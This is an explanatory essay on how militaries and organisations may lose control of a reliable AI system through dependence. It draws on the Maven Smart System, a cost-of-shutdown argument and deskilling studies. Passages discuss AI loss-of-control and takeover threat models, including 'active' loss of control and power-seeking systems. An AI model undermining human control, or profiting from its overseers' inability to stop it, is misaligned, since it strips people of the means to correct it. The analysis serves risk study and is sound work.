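# Dependence on a single AI system and the loss of human control over a military or organisation

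## The argument and where it comes from

People can lose control of an AI system that works well and has never resisted them if they come to depend on it too much. This worry applies above all to organisations. For example, an army or a company gives one system the work of tracking stock, planning transport and passing messages, and the staff who used to do that work move on. The people in charge still have the right to stop the system, but doing so would now cause too much disruption.

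In an invented example, the supply command of an army at war relies on one AI system to keep the stock records for every depot, choose the route and time for every convoy, and send the orders to drivers and quartermasters. In the third week of a campaign, two officers notice that fuel keeps going to a depot that has not requested any, while a brigade forty kilometres away runs down its reserve. The system may have a fault, or it may have better data than they do on next week's fighting. Their general could order it shut off within the hour. But the clerks who kept the ledgers moved to other posts two years ago, the only current stock records are inside the system, and nobody on the staff has planned a convoy by hand since training. The officers estimate that going back to telephones and spreadsheets would leave front-line units short of fuel for ten days, so they send a query to the contractor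 and leave the system running.

These officers work in command and control, the military term for the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders gather information, decide and give orders. (The US military already has an AI-enabled platform for this, the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir.) Their *dependence* on the system is how much the command would lose, and for how long, if someone withdrew it and the staff used the best available substitute. In this case, the loss would be ten days of fuel shortages. Heavy use does not necessarily create dependence. For example, an office may run every letter through a spell-checker and lose almost nothing if the spell-checker stops working. An organisation can keep its dependence low by maintaining a *fallback*, the people, skills, records and tools with which it could do the work if the system stopped. The supply command has let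 its fallback lapse, so the system has become a *single point of failure*, a component whose failure stops the whole organisation's work.

The usual definitions of *loss of control* differ on whether it includes cases where people could regain control, but only at great cost. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which surveys the definitions, cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which describes the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Taken literally, this definition means the general is still in control, since he can shut the system down whenever he likes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, does include such cases. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining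 control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole framework on the difference between extremely costly and impossible, but it deals only with catastrophes, and a muddled supply command would rarely be one.

The dependence argument defines loss of control as the state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system without more harm than they can accept. This definition applies at any scale, and it means that people can lose or regain control while the software stays the same. The general could accept ten bad days in a peacetime garrison but not in the third week of a campaign, so he would be in control of the system only in the garrison.

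### The four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. An organisation gains by giving more of its coordination, logistics and communications to one AI system, so it does.
2. The people, skills and tools that did this work before then disappear.
3. Stopping or overruling the system comes to cost more than leaders will bear.
4. A system that leaders cannot afford to stop or overrule, and that has discretion, holds real authority.

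Therefore people lose control, although no one attacked or rebelled.

Discretion is a system's freedom to choose between actions when its users have not specified which to take. A conveyor belt has none, but a system told to keep the brigades supplied has a good deal, because the instruction does not specify which brigade should go without when fuel runs short. Real authority is effective control over decisions, as distinct from the recognised right to make them, which the general never loses.

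Losing a fallback can lead to a loss of control because it raises the level of certainty needed to justify stopping the system. Suppose the officers put the probability of a fault at *p*. A faulty system left running would do harm *H*, and stopping the system would do harm *C* whether or not it is faulty. Stopping reduces the expected harm only if *pH* > *C*, that is, if *p* > *C/H*. While clerks and ledgers are still in place, *C* might be a tenth of *H*, and the officers should stop the system if they think a fault is more than 10 per cent likely. If the fallback decays until *C* is eight tenths of *H*, they must be more than 80 per cent sure. Once *C* exceeds *H*, even proof of a fault would not justify stopping, and the command keeps using a system that everyone in it knows is defective.

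Overruling a single order is sometimes less disruptive than doing without the system altogether. An officer can turn one convoy round, for example. But if the system planned the other convoys on the assumption that this one would arrive, an officer who cannot redo the plan by hand will not know how the change affects them.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but any of them could be false on its own. An organisation might adopt the system and keep its clerks, or lose them and be able to hire others within the week. Leaders might accept far greater losses than anyone expected. These are factual questions about how organisations behave, but the claim about authority depends partly on what "authority" means. A sceptic could reply that a general who tolerates a system's choices is still making a choice. This reply is persuasive while he has a tolerable alternative, but less so as that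 alternative gets worse.

### From Forster to *Superintelligence Strategy*

The oldest full picture of a society losing its fallback is E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909). People live alone in underground cells, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, light, food and conversation. In the last part, society abolishes respirators, which people need to visit the surface. A few lecturers complain, but everyone else accepts the change because visiting the surface is now considered eccentric. Forster adds that the ruling committee announced the change but did not cause it. The Machine is still a human tool "in theory", but people no longer understand it as a whole. Its original designers left full directions when they died, and each of their successors has mastered only a portion.

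Then the music develops a fault, the bath water stinks and the beds fail to appear. The committee responsible for repairs admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. When communications fail everywhere at once, some of the people in the tunnels scream for respirators. The heroine's door still opens because it hangs on a simple hinge and doesn't depend on the central power station. Forster saw how calmly people give up a fallback when the emergency it is meant for seems remote. The Machine breaks down without anyone in the story considering whether to switch it off.

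Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, argued that people can lose control of a machine even when it works perfectly. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in *Science*, he rejected the view that people can always intervene in a machine they have built. He granted that we may be able to understand any machine we build, but warned that we might not understand it before it acts, and our criticism would then come too late to matter. In his business example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

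Besides the problem of speed, Wiener argued that automation deprives the operator of "an effective understanding" of how the machine reaches its conclusions, so he lacks the information he needs to decide whether to intervene. Wiener compared him to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. In the arithmetic above, this explains why *p* stays low, since the officers at the depot never learn enough to be sure. Wiener also anticipated the claim about real authority when he wrote that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his duller Roman master. The cost of stopping the machine plays little part in his account, and his factory owner would gladly have stopped it had he known in time. In an interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener attributed the danger to "intellectual laziness",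 which suggests a failing that alert people could correct.

The idea that people might recognise their dependence on machines and still be unable to end it comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. He killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign and set out his views in a manifesto that two American newspapers printed under duress. The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted a passage from it in a book. Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read the passage there and learned only on turning the page that Kaczynski had written it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in *Wired*, Joy called the bombings murderous and "criminally insane", but said that he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning and felt bound to confront it.

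The passage describes a gradual drift into dependence, in which people neither hand over power on purpose nor have it seized by machines. They would let machines make more decisions because those decisions brought better results, until the decisions needed to keep society running were too complex for humans to make. By then people could not turn the machines off, because doing so "would amount to suicide". This supplies the missing *C* and completes the argument in outline, since knowing that something is wrong no longer helps. Kaczynski's conclusion relies on the huge assumption that machines do everything better than people, but an organisation can reach the same position under much weaker conditions. The system only has to outperform the staff it replaced at a few functions that everything else depends on, and the consequences of stopping it only have to be worse than the leaders will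 accept.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, applies the idea to institutions. It lists "militaries and companies" that grow too dependent on automation as one of three sources of a loss of control. The other two are a person who deliberately releases a dangerous system and automated AI research that outruns its safeguards. Under the heading "Erosion of Control", the paper describes AI systems that begin with emails and administrative work and go on to supervise departments and supply chains. Keeping up with their pace requires more AI. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes more disruptive. A military that tried to remove its AI would face rivals that had kept theirs. Hendrycks, Schmidt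 and Wang stress that each step looks sensible when someone takes it, "justified by time saved or costs reduced".

This adds competition to the argument, as a reason why an organisation that sees the danger may go ahead regardless. The paper itself reflects this pressure. It calls careful integration of AI into command and control "increasingly essential" for military strength, even though it elsewhere lists meaningful human control over such uses of AI among the problems with no simple technical solution.

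The passage provides little evidence. It consists of an argument from incentives and an analogy with power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. The analogy illustrates well why a system people depend on is hard to shut off, but it is a poor guide to whether that system would gain authority over them. A town cannot do without electricity, yet the grid does not govern the town, because it has almost no discretion over what the town does.

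These writers also discuss different scales, which the history tends to obscure. Forster and Kaczynski wrote about all of humanity, while Hendrycks and colleagues move between a firm, an army and a whole economy. Humanity has no one else to turn to for help, but a supply command can borrow logisticians from an ally or recall the clerks who left two years ago, so its loss of control ought to be easier to reverse. But it also has an enemy, who may not allow it the ten days.

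### Neither a takeover nor a breakdown

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. It adds that most attention has gone to the active kind, in cases where nobody designed the system to behave that way. That is still a fair description. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), for example, reviews only systems that seek power. The supply command is a case of passive loss of control, but the 2025 definition doesn't fully describe it, because its officers may oversee the system quite well and see the fault, yet lack the means to fix it.

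The 2026 edition of the safety report lists three factors in a takeover: capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives the opportunity. Dependence does not require a harmful propensity. If engineers test a system for years and find no sign of deception or resistance, a takeover seems less likely, but the organisation has a stronger reason to dismiss its remaining clerks and so become more dependent. Dependence also supplies the opportunity that a takeover would need, because an organisation that cannot function without a system cannot readily stop it, whether it is faulty or hostile.

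A breakdown also differs in that everybody can see when a system crashes, and no one has to decide whether to stop it. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call abrupt failures of interacting systems "decisive". They give the flash crash of 2010 as a small example, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and drove markets down within minutes before people restored order. They class dependence and the loss of human abilities as "accumulative" risks, which have no such moment and do not require any single AI system to behave badly. In the supply command, the system still works and orders go out every hour, most of them good.

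An accidental outage causes much of the disruption that an organisation's leaders would have to accept if they shut the system down themselves. Outage records are therefore one of the few ways to measure how dependent an organisation has become.

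## Why so much work gathers in one system

An outage can do that much damage only if an organisation has put much of its work in one system. Organisations do this because coordination, logistics and communications need each other's data. Before the supply command sends a convoy, its staff have to know what each depot holds, which roads are open, which lorries have drivers, where the enemy is and which brigade should get fuel first. Then they have to send orders to the drivers and update the stock record when the fuel leaves. If each of these facts is kept in a separate tool, clerks spend their days copying data between them, and some of it is out of date before they finish.

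Software can do the copying, but the number of connections grows quickly. Any pair of tools may need a link, so *n* separate tools need up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. That is 45 links for ten tools and 190 for twenty. If every tool connects to one hub instead, ten tools need only ten links and twenty need twenty. The actual saving is smaller because many pairs, such as a weather feed and a payroll system, never need to exchange data, but it tends to grow as an organisation adds tools.

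The hub also makes a failure worse. Without one, a broken tool disables at most nine links, and the other 36 keep working. If the hub breaks, all ten tools lose contact with each other. If all ten tools used a common data format, each would need only one translator, so an organisation could get much of the saving without a hub. But one manager with a budget can buy a hub, while a common format requires ten owners to agree on it and stick to it for years.

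### From drone video to strike orders

The Maven Smart System shows how this happens. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, launched Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, which specialises in combining data from many sources, joined the project soon afterwards. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

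The project began with intelligence analysis. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how its founding director, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, turned it towards connecting intelligence with operations. He partnered with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad. The corps tested the software in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, and developers revised it in 90-day cycles based on soldiers' feedback. At least 21 companies took part.

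A Maven user works from a map on a screen. Computer-vision models scan drone video and satellite images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst checks the label, and a few clicks turn the box into a detection and move it into a workflow. The software then proposes a ranked list of aircraft or other weapons within reach, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. Commanders approve the request on the same platform, and the user orders the strike and watches the result without changing screens.

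Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a public demonstration in March 2026 that this process used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Linking every pair of nine systems takes 36 links. Cukor has said that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time getting data together and 3 per cent analysing it. His figure is rough, and he had an interest in the matter because his own programme set out to solve this problem, but it is consistent with the number of possible links. By 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on the project CSIS cites. Connecting those sources in pairs could take 15,931 links, so nobody would do it that way.

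Maven users could later use Palantir's software to put questions in ordinary language to Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. A former technology chief of the project told Manson that such models can suggest courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official told her that the models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

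The best-known evidence of how far Maven can reduce staffing comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff during the American-led war in Iraq, and that many regard as the most efficient in US military history. She interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on the system, and watched one exercise. She leaves out operational details, so readers cannot check by what measure the two cells performed equally. The smaller cell was also firing at practice targets rather than fighting a war. The hundred-to-one ratio may well overstate the software's effect, but few commanders would turn down even a ten-to-one reduction in staff.

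The claim in premise 1 that an organisation gains is well supported for speed and labour, but much less so for the quality of decisions. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, the AI policy researchers Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report that Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time in the corps's 2024 evaluations, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. They add that the Pentagon has no independent testing that could show whether the gap has closed.

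### The Iran war and the spread of Maven

The 2026 war with Iran made Maven famous. According to CSIS, the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Terrill reported in Military Times that defense officials claim more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours and say the system processes about six million pages of text a day. Stanley gives a figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

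These figures measure output, but not how many of Maven's identifications were correct or how much of the work the software did. Kane and Chaudhry argue that nobody inside or outside the programme could say how many identifications were correct. One former senior defense official said that AI was not running the war, and complained that people who watched Stanley's demonstration had concluded that it was (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*).

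On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record", a formally approved programme with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. He wanted AI-enabled decision-making to become "the cornerstone" of the Pentagon's strategy for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), its plan to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of every service. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told DefenseScoop that this status was as permanent as a Pentagon programme can get (*Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*). The Pentagon had already signed a five-year contract for Maven in May 2024 with a ceiling of $480 million, which it raised to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. Its budget request for 2027 includes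 $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system for managing battles.

Maven's user base also grew, from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Mazol linked the increase to the war. But Palantir claims that the number of users had already been doubling every six months for more than two years. At that rate it would have passed 100,000 by the summer anyway, so the war may explain little of the growth.

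The change most relevant to the supply command is that Maven is now used for more than targeting. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* reports that Stanley told a conference the Pentagon was finding uses for it in logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgeting. He said it had already replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data. Planners had learned from the war that they needed a picture of their munitions 90 days ahead, which nobody can produce from targeting data alone. The same need to combine different kinds of data led the supply command to bring its stock records and convoy plans together.

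At DefenseScoop's conference, though, Stanley said the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not at integrating supply chains and logistics all the way back to procurement, Harper reports. US Transportation Command, which moves American forces around the world, calls Maven one of several tools it uses. Much targeting work is now done in Maven, but its use in logistics is still mostly planned.

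The Marine Corps has gone furthest in opening up access to Maven. In August 2025 it bought unlimited access for a long list of commands, and from 1 October 2026 it extended this to units at every level, including the reserves. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that each command must now appoint someone to lead the system's adoption. Having an account does not mean relying on it, however. About 5,500 Marines, a small part of the service, used Maven in the month before an August 2026 training meeting, although the Corps had by then moved its situation reports onto it.

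NATO acquired its own version of Maven in 2025. Colonel Arnel David, who runs the programme, said the alliance was "drowning with data", according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. The system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026 and is authorised to run on classified networks, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. Poland's defence ministry also intends to buy Maven. Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir* lists logistics management among the system's purposes.

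### Why organisations keep adding to it

Hendrycks and colleagues argued that competition drives organisations to adopt AI even when they see the danger. This happens in war because acting slightly too late can be as bad as not acting at all. Suppose that each side's missile launchers need twenty minutes to fire and drive away. A targeting cell that takes fifteen minutes can hit them, while one that takes an hour hits an empty field, however careful its work. The slower method was no handicap while both sides used it, but it becomes one as soon as the enemy gets faster, even though its users are as skilled as before.

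Pentagon leaders clearly share this view. Stanley has said that continuing in the old way is now the riskiest option, and Feinberg justified his order by the need to keep an advantage in decision-making. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. This is evidence that leaders feel enough pressure to act, but not that a rival has made their old methods worthless. The published figures from the Iran war measure American speed, and they would look much the same if no rival had a comparable system. Kane and Chaudhry also warn that haste can backfire, because soldiers work around systems they don't trust.

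Much of Maven's growth has more ordinary causes. Emelia Probasco, who wrote the study of the Scarlet Dragon exercises, told DefenseScoop that the system was growing because people liked it. She doubted it would have grown so fast if it had become a program of record earlier, with all the rules that brings. So work began to gather in Maven well before anyone at the top ordered it.

Units also adopt a system because other units already use it. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025) says that Maven had become the standard platform for coordinating strikes across several major commands, and that the Corps selected it to meet its own need. A headquarters that chose something else would have to translate everything it sent to its neighbours. Training will probably strengthen this effect. Stenson's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate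 Maven C2 smart system* (2026) reports that the Army has begun to build Maven into its courses. More officers will therefore arrive at their next post already knowing how to use it.

Security rules also encourage units to build on existing systems. New software normally needs official authorisation before it can run on a military network, and Kane and Chaudhry write that this can take twelve to eighteen months. But a Marine unit that builds its tool inside an already approved platform needs no further cybersecurity approval, according to *Enterprise AI, Data, and Software Platforms*, Semper Admin Portal's guide to a Marine Corps order of July 2026. Under the same order, units are to check the approved platforms before they buy anything separate. An officer with an urgent problem therefore has good reason to solve it inside a system the Corps already has, and the Corps can come to depend on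 one platform without anyone deciding that it should.

### Which part is single

Whether all this work has ended up in one system depends on which layer of the system one counts, because an organisation can have many suppliers at one layer and only one at another. A Maven user relies on at least four layers. The *model* is the trained AI, such as Claude or one of the vision models that draw the yellow boxes. The *platform* is the software that connects models to data, users and tasks. The model and platform run on a *cloud*, a set of computers in data centres, and a *communications network* carries information between the cloud and the user.

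Several companies supplied Maven's vision algorithms, and Probasco found that soldiers switched some off when they noticed the accuracy falling. They could do this with little disruption because the rest of the platform kept working. They had no such choice with language models, because Claude was the only one available on the classified networks that Maven used. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that he could not simply turn on another. After a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal, and on 1 May 2026 it increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

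The platform layer has one supplier. When the Army placed a small order for Maven in January 2026, it bought from Palantir without competition because it believed only one company could provide the product, according to the contracts database HigherGov. Palantir says its software works with many models, which helps customers change models but not platforms.

Sources disagree about who owns Maven. Terrill writes that the government owns it and Palantir developed it, and Vincent quotes a Marine Corps message that calls it government-owned commercial software run by contractors. Stanley called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product" in his demonstration, and he has told companies that the department would rather pay for a licence than own software. The Pentagon described the purchase as $795 million of "software licenses" in its May 2025 contract notice, which appears in OrangeSlices AI's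 *US Army awards $795M Mod to Palantir contract*.

Both descriptions may be partly right, because "Maven" includes both the military's data and the software that handles it. Under Palantir's terms for a different customer, the customer keeps its content and Palantir keeps its intellectual property. If the Maven contract follows the same pattern, the government owns its data and rents the software. It is unclear from the notice who owns the features that Palantir developed with soldiers. For an organisation that wants to leave, this matters more than the word "owned", because it could keep all its data and still have no software to use it with.

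The cloud and the network can each have a different owner too. According to AFCEA, Colonel David insists that NATO has full sovereignty over its Maven because the data sit on NATO's own servers, in its own data centre, and NATO controls the updates. But owning the servers is little help to soldiers who reach them through someone else's network. In October 2026 Palantir told worried Europeans that NATO's system had no "kill switch". They were worried because Ukraine had reported restrictions on its use of Starshield, a military satellite service that relies on SpaceX's Starlink satellites (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*). Terminals stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which made it harder to use interceptor drones.

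Since a user needs all four layers at once, extra suppliers at one layer still leave the user exposed to failures at the other three. If each layer works 99 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all four work at once about 96 per cent of the time (0.99⁴), and the user loses about 14 days of service a year. Adding a second model that takes over instantly whenever the first fails makes the model layer almost perfectly reliable, but the user still loses about 11 days to the other three layers. Having eight AI companies as suppliers therefore protects the Pentagon well against trouble with one model, provided that it can switch between them quickly, but hardly at all against trouble with its only platform.

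The layers also differ in how much discretion they have. A network that only carries messages has as little as the power grid. A model that suggests which target should come first has some, and so does the part of the platform that ranks the available aircraft. An army with one network and several competing models could suffer a severe outage, but no single model would shape all its choices.

### How far consolidation has gone

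*Are We Building 'The Entity'?*, an article on Military.com, argues that there is no evidence of a unified AI system controlling US military operations and that current systems are fragmented and specific to their missions. The Pentagon calls CJADC2 "not a single system, but a series of interconnected capabilities". In April 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the services were duplicating each other's work on CJADC2, that data rules were too restrictive and that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the work. The Marine Corps is enthusiastic about Maven but lists it as one of six approved platforms.

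These are good reasons to reject the idea of a single AI commander. Premise 1 is only that work can keep moving into one system long before all of it is there. Managers also give duplicated effort as a reason for buying a hub, and the auditors reported eleven months before Feinberg's order. The phrase "interconnected capabilities" doesn't specify what connects them. If the connections all run through one platform, that platform is a single point of failure, even with dozens of separate tools around it.

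A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that using a platform to see and share information is fundamentally different from using it to run command and control. If Palantir made Maven "the platform of platforms" for CJADC2, the official said, the military would be locked in for a decade. The Pentagon declined to say whether it intends Maven to have that role.

Counting systems can also overstate their variety, because separate systems may share software from one supplier. The Army has a project separate from Maven called Next Generation Command and Control, for which the weapons company Anduril announced an award of up to $1.8 billion in October 2026. Palantir's software forms part of the project's data layer, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. If so, a fault in software common to both systems, or a dispute with Palantir, could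 affect them at the same time.

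## How people lose the ability to work without the system

Premise 2 is that an organisation that gathers its work in one platform will lose the people, skills and tools that used to do the work, even though it could keep them. The supply command, for example, has lost its officers' skill at planning convoys, the clerks who kept its ledgers, and the records, forms, routines and older software that made manual work possible.

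The effects of these losses multiply. Suppose the command could bring back 30 per cent of its clerks, and each now worked at 80 per cent of the old speed. With good records, they would do 24 per cent of the old work (0.3 × 0.8). Without records, they would do almost none, however many came back, because they could not plan a fuel convoy, for example, without knowing which depots had fuel.

Records and tools can also take the longest to rebuild. A general can recall a clerk in days, and an officer who once knew how to plan convoys will probably relearn it in weeks. But a ledger that stopped two years ago can't be relied on until someone has counted the stock in every depot, and the stock keeps moving while they count. Manual procedures need people who can both send and receive orders, so a paper order is useless if nobody at the depot still handles them. An old program may need a new licence,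 a machine to run on and the same slow security approval as new software. Retraining may have to wait until the records and tools are ready, since people relearn a job by doing it with its tools.

Records often cost little to keep. If the system saved the stock figures every night in a file that any clerk could open, the command would never lose more than a day's data. But to preserve skills, the command has to keep staff on salary and give them regular practice.

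### Bainbridge on operators who only watch

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* is the classic account of how operators lose skill. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

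Operators who only watch an automated system get no practice controlling it. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while beginners overshoot and overcorrect, so the process swings around the target. After a long spell of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may handle the controls like a beginner and may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also take over only when something is already wrong, when the job takes more skill than usual.

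Bainbridge distinguished this loss of practice from not knowing what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over within a minute has no time to do this. The supply command would have this problem even if its officers practised convoy planning every week. When they stopped the system, they would know how to plan a convoy but not where the existing convoys were or why the system had sent them there.

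Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator cannot check its reasoning as it works and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

The paper also explains why an organisation may not notice its fallback decaying. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have. A plant could therefore seem safe for years after automation but become fragile as those people retired. She added that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely need to intervene.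 A manager looking for savings would be tempted to cut that training because the emergencies it prepares for never seem to happen.

Bainbridge inferred much of this from earlier studies and did not measure how fast any particular skill fades. She also knew of a plant where operators resisted this process, switching to manual control during the night shift unless managers stayed through it.

### Pilots, endoscopists and programmers

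Airline pilots are a good test because they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows a pilot how to steer, switched off. Even so, when the pilots flew an arrival without either, they strayed off course on just one of 48 assigned courses. They did worse at holding their speed in aborted landings, missing 12 of 32 speed targets in one set-up.

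The pilots had more serious trouble with the thinking that goes with flying. The researchers took away the computer that manages the route and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons, which they had all learned to do but no longer practised. They missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet, compared with five of 48, by an average of 732 feet, when they hand-flew the arrival. The researchers also secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, then introduced failures that the pilots often struggled to recognise.

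Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots before they began to use automation, so their results show which skills are weak but not how far each has declined. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer did measure changes in skill over time. They trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and their sense of position had deteriorated. Tracking stock and planning convoys are thinking tasks too, so the supply command's officers have probably lost a good deal of their skill. They might have lost less if they had supervised the system closely, since in Casner's simulator experiment, pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at the thinking tasks.

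The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 and then used it only on some days. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before (226 of 795) and in 22.4 per cent afterwards (145 of 648). All 19 doctors were experienced, with an average of nearly 28 years in the work.

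A fall of a fifth within months is alarming, but the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or different patients could explain part of the fall, although it persisted when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors still found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before.

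On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, still below the original 28.4 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors' unaided performance had declined and the AI only partly made up for this. But the figures would look much the same if something unrelated to AI had lowered detection on all days and the AI had helped a little.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline in doctors' detection of polyps after they stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of patients before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped, a difference that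 could easily be chance. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had the AI, and afterwards were no worse than when they started.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether. The decline may therefore come from a habit of attention that wears off once people stop using AI. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have come to rely on it, since they found no more polyps with it than without. If the habit explanation is right, an organisation that gives up an AI system for good can expect its people to recover much of their skill. But at first their skills would be reduced, as the Polish doctors' were, and an army at war may not be able to wait for them to improve.

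Other medical evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence of deskilling and found only the Polish study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained conventionally, but it compared only six doctors.

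Pilots and endoscopists had their skills before the machines arrived, but Bainbridge also worried about later generations, who might never acquire them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this directly. The 52 programmers in the trial had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library that none of them had used before, and half of them had a chat assistant that could write all the code on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group averaged about 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper itself gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The groups differed most on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check an AI's work. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

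Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Four participants who had it write all their code averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts, and wrote the code themselves, averaged 65 per cent and took only two or three minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the second group may have scored higher because they were keener to learn. Participants also took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the trial didn't measure what they would remember a month later.

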